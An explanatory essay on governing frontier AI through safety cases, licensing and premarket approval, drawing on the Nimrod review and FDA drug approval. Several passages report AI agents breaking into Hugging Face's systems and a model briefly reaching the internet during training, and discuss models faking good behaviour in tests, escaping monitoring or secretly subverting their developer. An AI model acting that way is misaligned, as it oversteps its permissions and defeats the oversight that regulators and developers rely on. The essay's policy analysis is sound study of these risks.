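A separate rule in the regulations barred an operator from running an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. Under regulations from 1984, operators of the most hazardous industrial sites on land already had to send the Executive a written safety report much like a safety case, but they did not have to wait for the Executive to accept it. Without the acceptance rule in the 1992 regulations, an operator would have written the same case with the same evidence, but could have started pumping oil before the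 Executive had finished reading it.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, and that a careful safety case should have revealed the danger.

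Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is a harsh account of how the safety case went wrong. In effect, the case assumed its conclusion. Those involved widely believed that the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and saw little need to look closely at the remaining hazards. By Haddon-Cave's count, the case left around 40 per cent of the hazards open and around 30 per cent unclassified.

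Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, made a more general criticism in 2011. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe. Clymer and colleagues draw a related point from her work, that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and evaluators may not notice. An evaluator could check every box in Alder's diagram and still miss a danger that the diagram leaves out.

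It is hard to know how often this happens. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is difficult to produce. They also report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. That is some evidence, but people who write them for a living may have the same bias when they judge their own method.

### Making someone look for the holes

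One reply to Leveson is to make searching for defeaters part of writing the safety case. Before the fine-tuning begins, Alder's staff could list every way it might fail and what result would remove each doubt. A record of the doubts that remain would be more useful to a reviewer than a page of successes. But a team that shares an assumption will probably not list it as a doubt, just as the Nimrod's engineers did not.

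Independent reviewers may not share the assumption that the system is safe. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. A formally independent reviewer may lack the time or incentive to examine a safety case closely.

Haddon-Cave suggested replacing the safety case with a "risk case", so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and have a group of outside experts write an opposing risk case. The two sides would answer each other, ideally over several rounds and partly in person, and an evaluator would decide after reading both cases. Clymer and colleagues compare this to putting the AI system on trial. They recommend that regulators fund the outside experts, so that the risk case gets at least as much effort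 as the safety case.

This seems the best of the replies, because it makes finding the sixth box someone's job. It would be expensive, though, and the experts would need real access, since they would probably have to fine-tune Alder-3 themselves to show that Alder's fine-tuning was inadequate. A trial also needs a rule for ties. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case should treat the system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, but this is a convention for writing safety cases, and it decides a tie only if the evaluator or the law adopts it.

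Clymer and colleagues add that the review should continue after release. Auditors should check whether the case still holds, for example when users find new ways around a model's safeguards, and the authority should withdraw certification if it doesn't.

### When inability arguments run out

An inability argument works only for weak models, so Clymer and colleagues describe three others and illustrate all four with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a good security firm says that it is safe (deference). Developers will probably need the other three arguments as their models improve. A system able to do half of all intellectual work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that an inability argument has to rule out.

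In at least one field, cybersecurity, it has quickly become harder to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that evaluations strongly suggested current systems could not escape to an unmonitored server or survive by themselves on the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a danger level for cyberattack in the company's own policy.

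The other arguments are harder to make. A control argument has to show that restrictions such as monitoring will hold against a model or user trying to defeat them. A trustworthiness argument has to rule out that a model is behaving well during tests only to misbehave later, which Clymer and colleagues expect will need fundamental advances in research. Deference to an AI adviser raises the same problem, since somebody must first show that the adviser is honest. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments, and none got full marks for all three of being practical soon, giving strong evidence and still working on very powerful systems.

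Clymer and colleagues also want the case to cover more than a single copy of a model. A company may run millions of copies, along with monitoring software and staff who review what the software flags. Developers would first look for ways each group of these components could cause a catastrophe by itself, then for ways the groups could cause one together. Otherwise a developer might show that each copy is harmless on its own but miss the harm a thousand copies could do by cooperating.

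### Who reads the case

Buhl and colleagues treat use by companies and use by governments separately because the same safety case can have very different effects depending on who receives it. Inside a company, one team could write the case, another could review it, and senior managers could use it to decide whether to train or release a model. Writing the argument down can expose gaps in it, and makes it easier to see what else changes when a safeguard stops working. Buhl and colleagues think the extra cost would be modest for a company that already manages its risks well, and would come mostly from keeping and organising records.

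A government could require companies to submit their safety cases without having the power to block a release. Officials would learn how the best developers test their models, and could use this knowledge to write rules for everyone else. A government could also use a safety case to decide whether a company has met a duty to manage risk. It might refuse permission until it accepts the case, as the offshore regulator does, or allow the release and examine the case only if something goes wrong, to decide whether the developer was negligent.

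Instead of requiring safety cases, regulators could write specific rules, such as requiring every developer to run a certain test. Buhl and colleagues note that rules are usually public and easy for outsiders to check, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Officials must also use their judgement to assess a safety case, so they may treat similar companies differently or come to rely on the industry's view of what is good enough. But safety cases let developers use whatever methods suit their models, and officials don't have to guess years in advance which tests will matter. Buhl and colleagues think this approach suits frontier AI, where the technology changes quickly and the extra work would fall on a handful of rich companies. They limit this conclusion to the highest-risk systems.

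The drawback of this flexibility is that a regulator that cannot write a good rule may also struggle to recognise a bad safety case. Buhl and colleagues list the lack of capacity to review cases among the main obstacles.

### OpenAI's training runs

Companies have started to apply the idea to themselves. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), one lab promised in its 2025 policy to "develop an affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This appears to be Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

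OpenAI went further after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In August it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, until it had "more evidence of alignment", as quoted by Help Net Security. Alignment here means that the model does what its developers intend. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

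Safety cases for AI mostly concern release, but a model can cause harm during training if it escapes its test environment. OpenAI wants the documentation before a training run continues, so a run already under way would need it too.

The requirement is also looser than the title suggests, because a run could satisfy it with documents that fall short of a safety case. OpenAI says the documentation would "ideally" amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

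*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press article by 卜, describes the procedure in detail. A colleague outside the training team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must activate a plan to pause all the affected training.

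The dissent is a small risk case, and the veto lets one doubtful reviewer stop a run. But OpenAI's employees write both the argument and the dissent, and its executives make the decision and can change the procedure. No outside authority has to accept the case, so the arrangement resembles the 1992 offshore rules with the oil company acting as its own regulator. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of existing practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He was uneasy about how much they relied on listing known problems, which is close to Leveson's complaint.

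OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them briefly got onto the internet, and resumed on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. Three weeks later, Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Whether these should have triggered another pause depends on whether a claim in the safety case relied on the vulnerable parts of the system, and only someone who had read the case could tell.

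Some of the people who did this work doubted that OpenAI was ready for it. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its model launches, resigned and wrote that the company was not as careful as he thought necessary, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. In the autumn it dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The three deny acting outside their jobs, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the dissents will be less honest, because an honest dissent requires an employee willing to tell senior managers that a large training run should stop.

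By November OpenAI said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company. The claims are that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

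Apollo's finding on detectability may matter more than the other three claims. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence, and Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo concludes that one of the claims is false, OpenAI will still decide whether to stop a training run.

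## Licensing: permission to carry on an activity

If OpenAI needed a licence to train frontier models, an outside authority could order it to stop a training run and revoke its licence if it refused. The authority would keep this power for as long as the company trained such models.

### The life of a licence

Suppose the legislature in Alder's country decides that nobody may train a frontier model without a licence. The law has to specify who must apply, for example every company that uses more than a set amount of computation in training. Alder exceeds that amount, so it sends the authority an account of its security, its testing staff and its owners. Officials compare the account with the criteria in the law, visit the offices, and issue or refuse the licence.

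As conditions of its licence, Alder might have to keep its model weights on isolated servers, report serious incidents within three days, and notify the authority before any very large training run. Inspectors check whether it does. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern in industries such as banking and air travel, where a company gets permission before it starts, reports regularly to the government, and follows rules that make the activity safer.

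Many licences expire, so the holder has to qualify again. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) point out in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that a company could promise good behaviour to get a licence and later break that promise. They suggest audits and renewals, which they compare with checks that older drivers can still see and hear well enough. Between renewals, an authority must find a breach to stop Alder, but at renewal Alder would normally have to show that it still qualifies.

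According to the National Archives text of the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally give a licence holder written notice of a problem and a chance to correct it before suspending or revoking the licence. A company with a federal explosives licence, for example, gets 15 days to respond under ATF's *Opportunity for compliance*. An agency can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. If inspectors found Alder's weights on an unlocked office laptop, the agency would probably argue that the risk of theft was too urgent to allow time for notice and correction.

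If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the Act also keeps the old licence valid until the agency decides. A newcomer has to wait for the agency's decision, which is due only "within a reasonable time". A long backlog would therefore leave Alder free to keep training while a start-up waited.

Revocation is a severe penalty, and an authority may be reluctant to use it on a popular product. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think Italy was right, but they report that many users suffered emotional distress when the services stopped. They conclude that regulators should check AI systems before people come to depend on them. But a licensing authority would face the same problem on a larger scale if it revoked a licence years after issuing it. A legislature would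 probably want milder penalties as well, such as fines, a cap on new users, or a ban on further training while existing services keep running.

### What the state can license

Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a government could license "either the activity or the entity". Other options exist, and the choice determines what the authority can stop by withdrawing the licence.

| Who or what needs the licence | Familiar example | What Alder loses if the authority withdraws it |
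|---|---|---|
| A person | A driver | One employee's or customer's right to use the model |
| A firm | A bank | All the work that the licence covers |
| A facility | A nuclear power station | Training at one data centre |
| An activity | Handling dangerous pathogens | That activity only, such as very large training runs |
| An outside verifier | A garage that certifies cars as roadworthy | A verifier, which Alder would have to replace |

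Someone outside the developer can hold the licence. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would require people to have a licence to use any AI model that European law classes as high-risk. Alder could then sell Alder-3 freely, but only licensed people could use it.

A government can license verifiers without requiring AI developers to use them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. One that stayed out could still build and sell models, but without that protection.

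Who holds the licence matters especially when the same software can help or harm people depending on who uses it. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of research on people who searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease. Months before those searches, their mouse movements tended to show slight tremors that only machine learning could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would license health care providers to look for such tremors and offer early diagnosis, but would refuse a licence to a company that meant to discriminate against the people it identified. An authority that ruled only on the software could not treat these two users differently. Drug regulators solve a similar problem by making some medicines available only on prescription, which works because the state separately licenses doctors.

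### When the authority must say yes

Some licensing authorities must issue a licence to anyone who meets the criteria, while others have discretion to refuse. A driving examiner cannot fail a good driver because the roads are already crowded, but a town council may be able to refuse a licence for another bar because the street has enough of them. American states long differed in this way over permits to carry a handgun. Most had to issue a permit to any applicant who met a list of criteria, but New York also required applicants to show a special need, until the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 2022.

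Proposals for AI licensing also differ in how much discretion they give officials. Anderljung and colleagues describe a deployment licence that a developer would get and keep by demonstrating compliance with specified safety standards, which leaves officials little room to refuse. Malgieri and Pasquale want officials to judge the system's purpose as well. Under their proposal, officials might allow facial recognition for finding terrorists but would refuse it for ticketing speeding drivers, even if it worked perfectly.

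If the authority must license every applicant that meets a list of criteria, applicants have some protection against favouritism. But the list covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw, so the authority could have to license a company that worries its inspectors. Discretion would let officials refuse that company, but it would also let them refuse one because they disliked its politics or preferred its competitor. A legislature could compromise by requiring the authority to license any company that meets the criteria, while letting it add conditions when inspectors find a danger the criteria do not cover.

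### Why American law calls an approval a licence

The National Archives text of the Administrative Procedure Act defines "license" to include an agency's "permit, certificate, approval, registration" and other forms of permission. An FDA decision to approve one drug therefore counts as a licence under the Act, and a lawyer can correctly call an "FDA for AI" a licensing scheme. The broad definition prevents agencies from avoiding the rules on notice and reasonable time by calling their licences something else.

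For policy, though, it hides the difference between licensing a company and approving a product. A company licence would cover Alder-4 as well as Alder-3, while under product approval Alder-4 would need its own approval. If Alder let a spy into its offices, it might lose a company licence, but an authority that had approved Alder-3 on its test results would have no obvious reason to withdraw that approval.

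Some permissions combine features of licensing and product approval. An authority can attach conditions to a product approval, and it can make approval of each product a condition of a company's licence. An export licence, despite its name, may cover only a single shipment.

### Development licences and deployment licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* considers licences at two stages, one of which is deployment. A developer might need a licence to release a new frontier model widely. Anderljung and colleagues compare this with the rule that companies may sell a drug only after proper testing. Since each new model would need its own licence, this amounts to premarket approval.

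Their development licence is closer to licensing in the strict sense. To get one, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for regulating models before release. Thieves can steal a model before then, and developers often let their own staff and paid testers use it first. Some companies may never release their best models, and may use them to develop other products instead. The United States already regulates some activities at the research stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspection.

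Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the systems of that time might burden developers too heavily for the risks involved. OpenAI's 2026 warnings about its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are the kind of evidence they had in mind, though advocates of licensing would still have to show that milder rules were not enough.

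Later in 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. According to the outline from Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, handling data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants. These conditions mostly concern how a company operates, and the outline doesn't require the body to approve test results before each release.

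Supporters often described the plan as if it licensed models. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* praised "issuing licenses for advanced general-purpose AI models", and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* called for the strictest scrutiny of the most capable models. The senators' outline is short enough to allow either reading. The archive behind AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* listed the framework as proposed but not enacted when it collected the text in September 2024.

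Malgieri and Pasquale make the most demanding proposal. They would presume that a high-risk AI system is unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its use and open to correction. A public authority would evaluate this justification before the system went on sale. Malgieri and Pasquale call the scheme licensing, but it combines affirmative safety, approval of each system, and the audits and renewals that usually come with a licence.

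Malgieri and Pasquale concede that such a standard may not look workable yet, and suggest beginning with the largest companies. A provider might, for example, have to demonstrate fairness and accuracy once its system affects more than a million people. But this check would come after release, so the first million people affected would have only the after-the-fact remedies that Malgieri and Pasquale consider inadequate.

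### Regulating the firm without a licence

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their example is a law that would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules for models depend on poor measures of danger. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That year OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it uses more computation on each question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, though it could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They also note that developers constantly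 adjust and combine their models, so a law that applies to each "new model" has to define when a changed model counts as new.

Some dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing its training methods, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have one model that can act independently but knows nothing secret about pathogens, and a weaker one that does. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together.

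Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise banks continuously. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers resembles a bank, because it keeps changing the model and has to keep defending it against attacks. The comparison fails if the developer publishes the weights, because supervising the company would do little about the copies other people have downloaded.

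None of this requires a licence. The rules for large developers could range from a duty to disclose risks to operating licences like those of nuclear plants, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between them. Under a disclosure rule, Alder would have to publish its findings and might be fined for hiding them, but it would not need permission to keep working.

A company might split itself into several smaller ones to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that such splits would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to small developers.

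### Does a licence protect the companies that have one?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them, and that keeping out new competitors is one of the benefits they want most. Later research on licensed occupations partly supports him. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing usually came with higher prices but seldom with better quality.

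One could easily suspect something similar in AI. Altman was running one of the leading companies when he asked the Senate for licensing, and *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper warns that regulation can strengthen established companies. If meeting the conditions of a licence cost $10 million a year, it would take up 1 per cent of a $1 billion research budget, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million.

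Start-ups would avoid this cost if the rule applied only to companies that spend more than $1 billion. Such companies are unlikely to give up because of a $10 million licence, so the evidence from licensed occupations such as hairdressing may not be very relevant to them. But a high threshold also exempts small companies that do something dangerous. Malgieri and Pasquale favour lighter duties for small firms but hesitate to exempt them completely, because a start-up could easily sell a harmful system for scoring students.

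The rules in a licensing law could favour established companies even if the fees were low. Under the American rule on renewals, a slow agency delays newcomers but not existing companies. Malgieri and Pasquale also mention that a law might treat AI applications already in use as licensed and require permission only for new ones. Existing companies could then keep selling products that no official had checked, while new competitors had to prove theirs safe. A legislature could avoid this by giving existing products a deadline to qualify for a licence.

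A high threshold may increase the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A regulator with so few companies to supervise would depend on them for information, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Anderljung and colleagues suggest consulting many interest groups, using independent experts, rotating officials between jobs, and making officials wait before they join a regulated company. The waiting period makes the job less attractive to the few people who understand frontier models well. Ball proposes several competing private verifiers instead of one regulator, with safeguards because developers might choose the most lenient verifier.

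### Is a licence to release a model censorship?

US courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. Requiring a licence to release an AI model may be a prior restraint, but only if the release counts as speech.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's training algorithms, because engineers write them in programming languages that other engineers can read and discuss. But they expect courts to treat the model's weights as instructions to a machine, because weights are trillions of numbers that nobody uses to express ideas to anyone else. They draw this distinction from the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged a requirement to get an export licence before publishing his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with him about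 the source code, which people can read, but did not extend its ruling to the version meant for machines. That decision does not bind courts today, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or AI output is speech.

Mark and Scher also think that the text a person produces with a model is probably that person's protected speech. Refusing to license Alder-3 because of the text it might produce could therefore restrict its users' speech, even if the weights had no protection.

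Malgieri and Pasquale reply that cities require permits for parades. Those permits let a city check that the streets will be safe without judging the marchers' message, and courts review such neutral rules less strictly. Malgieri and Pasquale also cite a 2021 Illinois ruling against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed a free-speech right to collect data on people's faces. The court applied an intermediate standard of review. But the law in that case required companies to get people's consent, not a licence, so the ruling gives little guidance on prior restraint.

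A pathogen test is harder to see as neutral, because the tester has to read what the model writes. Mark and Scher accept that a court might treat such a test as regulating content. The government would then have to show that its rule served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. They think a rule aimed at something as specific as biological weapons could pass. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid training for designated terrorist groups, even when the training was in peaceful conflict resolution and nobody had shown that an attack was imminent.

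The procedure may be a bigger problem than the purpose. Mark and Scher write that, unless the rule is neutral, a licensing scheme for speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. Clear standards rule out the broad discretion that would help officials respond to unforeseen dangers. The burden of proof is the opposite of the one in affirmative safety, which falls on the developer. If a court required the government to justify a refusal, Alder's mixed pathogen results alone would not be enough to deny Alder-3 a licence.

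The burden requirement comes from a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors, who ruled on each film separately. In 1990, the Supreme Court considered Dallas's licences for sex shops and adult cinemas. Three justices thought the city did not have to bear the burden because it was licensing businesses, not judging particular works. Three others disagreed. If later courts followed the first group, a licence for Alder as a company would be easier to defend than a decision on Alder-3.

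## Premarket approval: a decision on each product before release

A regulator that ruled on Alder-3 rather than on Alder would be doing what the FDA does with medicines. *Certified Safe* recounts the 1937 disaster that led to the American system for approving drugs. A drug company shipped 633 crates of a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

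### A new drug's route to the pharmacy

Suppose a company called Brook has a pill that lowers blood pressure in rats. Before testing the pill in people, Brook must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details, and a plan for the first trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin without the agency's approval.

The trials come in phases. In Phase I, a small group of mostly healthy volunteers takes the pill so that doctors can look for harmful effects. Phases II and III test whether the pill is safe and works in patients with high blood pressure. A single phase can last from a few months to four years. Carpenter and Ezell write that the FDA sees the results at roughly the same time as the company, though in less detail. That would make it hard for Brook to hide a bad trial.

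Brook then puts all its results into an application, which FDA specialists usually review in six to ten months. They can inspect Brook's sites and question its data before they decide. If they approve the application, Brook may sell this pill for the uses on its label. If Brook later invents another pill, it has to repeat the process for that pill, starting with tests on rats.

Brook still has duties after approval. It must report harmful side effects, and the FDA may require further trials. Companies are much less diligent about these later trials. They have less to gain from finishing a trial once their drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

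### Two routes for a medical device

The most innovative and risky medical devices need full premarket approval, which resembles drug approval. According to Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the maker's submission must include laboratory and animal tests for things such as toxicity, wear and shelf life, and clinical evidence that covers device failures, patients' complaints and the data for each subject.

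Many less risky devices go through a shorter process called 510(k), after a section of the 1938 Act. The maker has to show, often without a clinical trial, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device.

An equivalence route would suit AI developers, who often revise their models. Alder could release Alder-4 by showing that it is about as safe as Alder-3. But small differences can add up. If each version may score up to 10 per cent worse on a safety test than the one before, the seventh successor could score less than half as well as the original, even though every comparison was acceptable. Similar problems have occurred with medical devices. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled an artificial hip that the FDA had cleared through 510(k), because too many patients needed a second operation.

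### What a gate requires, and what happens if nobody answers

Every premarket review process has rules for what the company must submit, what standard the authority applies, and what happens if the authority does not decide in time. The FDA's rules differ from one process to another.

| Gate | What the company submits | Standard | If the FDA does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial of a drug | Animal results, manufacturing details, trial plan | No unreasonable risk to the volunteers | The trial may begin after 30 days |
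| Sale of a new drug | Results of all the trials, manufacturing data, proposed label | Safe for its stated use, and shown to work | The company may not sell it |
| 510(k) clearance of a device | Comparison with a device already on sale | Substantially equivalent | The company may not sell it |
| Full approval of a device | Laboratory, animal and clinical studies of that device | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and works | The company may not sell it |

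The rule that the FDA's silence counted as permission nearly let thalidomide into American pharmacies. Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge of the application, thought the safety evidence was poor. She kept telling Merrell that the application was incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. While she delayed, doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects.

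In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug, however long it took, and to prove that the drug worked. The FDA's control over sales had not protected everyone, because Merrell had already given samples to American doctors as part of its research. *Certified Safe* counts 17 abnormal births in the United States. The same law gave the FDA more control over human trials.

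Suppose the authority in Alder's country has 60 days to rule on Alder-3, and the law puts the burden of proof on Alder. If a missed deadline counts as approval, Alder can release the model on day 61 even if nobody has read the application, so the burden of proof has no effect. Officials might refuse hastily on day 59 to avoid this. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, a slow office delays a safe model as long as a dangerous one, and officials have less reason to hurry.

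### Weighing benefit as well as risk

The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits instead of requiring the risk to be below a fixed level. Some cancer drugs damage the heart, and the FDA approves them anyway because the cancer is likely to kill the patient sooner. It would probably reject a sleeping pill with the same side effect. Affirmative safety does set a fixed level, but under both approaches missing evidence counts against the company.

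If a regulator weighed benefit in the same way for AI, it could approve a model that slightly raised the risk of a pandemic but also helped scientists develop vaccines. Weighing the risk against the benefit is harder than it is for a cancer drug, because the patient whom the drug may harm is also the one it may cure, and can refuse it, while people who have never used Alder-3 could die in a pandemic that it helped to start.

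A drug application also differs from a safety case. It follows a standard format, with fixed places for manufacturing data, animal studies and clinical trials, so reviewers know where to find each. The company includes an analysis of benefits and risks, but it does not have to arrange its evidence to support one overall claim. The FDA's reviewers do much of that work when they reanalyse the data. The agency has asked for something closer to a safety case for a few products, such as pumps that deliver drugs into a patient's vein.

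### Why testing and the veto belong together

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. They would not use the term when a government refuses a business permission for reasons unrelated to tests, such as an unpaid fee or a missing form, as many governments do. Testing without a veto does not meet their definition either. A 2023 executive order required developers of some powerful models to report test results to the US government, but it did not let officials stop a release because of them. Carpenter points out that the FDA mostly inspects food without approving it.

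Each power makes the other more useful. Companies follow the FDA's trial rules because a badly run trial will not get a drug approved, and the trials give the FDA the data to make an informed decision. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the cost to companies comes from the experiments, not the decision.

Economists have modelled how premarket approval changes a company's behaviour. In a 2007 model by Carpenter and Michael Ting, the company starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but everyone can see the experiments. Carpenter and Ezell conclude from that model and a 2019 one by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani that companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably wants stronger evidence than the company needs to convince itself.

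Suppose Alder believes there is an 80 per cent chance that Alder-3 is safe, and would release any model it thought at least 70 per cent likely to be safe. Without a regulator, it has no reason to test further. Now suppose a regulator requires 95 per cent. In each round of testing, a safe model passes nine times in ten and an unsafe one passes half the time. Two passes in a row would raise the probability to about 93 per cent and three to about 96 per cent, so Alder needs three. About one in five models released at 80 per cent would be unsafe, compared with about one in 24 of those that also passed three rounds.

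The extra testing could also lead Alder to abandon a safe model. A safe model has a 27 per cent chance of failing at least one of the three rounds, and a single failure at the start would cut the probability that the model is safe from 80 per cent to 44 per cent. Alder might then give up if more testing would cost more than it expected to earn. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society is better off if the company decides. Whether this applies to a frontier model depends largely on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

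The calculation also assumes that the regulator sees every test. An unsafe model has a one-in-eight chance of passing three rounds in a row. But if Alder could secretly run the series ten times and report only the best one, its chance of reporting three passes for an unsafe model would rise to about 74 per cent.

Companies that expect to apply again also have a reason to behave well. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies earn more from new medicines than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so they need to keep the regulator's trust. *Certified Safe* argues that the same holds for AI developers, because newer models overtake older ones within about a year. It adds that aircraft makers need new approvals less often, which might help explain why Boeing was willing to mislead the US aviation regulator about its 737 MAX.

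### Does frontier AI fit?

Drug approval depends on conditions that people rarely notice because the pharmaceutical industry meets them. Carpenter and Ezell list these conditions and find that frontier AI fit several of them poorly in 2024, though they say the fit might improve. Two years later, some of the conditions look easier to meet, but the most important one does not.

To approve a product, a regulator has to be able to identify it. Every tablet of a medicine contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. An AI model changes whenever someone trains it further or builds new software around it, and it is unclear how much it can change before it becomes a new product. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were models connected to software that let them act, and a test of the model alone might not have shown what they could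 do. A regulator could partly solve this by approving a model together with its software and safeguards, as long as the developer ran everything on its own servers. If the developer published the weights, anyone could alter the approved product.

AI models also differ from drugs in the risk they pose before release. A failed drug can sit on a shelf for years without hurting anyone, but a thief can copy and use a model that failed its tests. Requiring approval before release could not have stopped the OpenAI model that got onto the internet during training.

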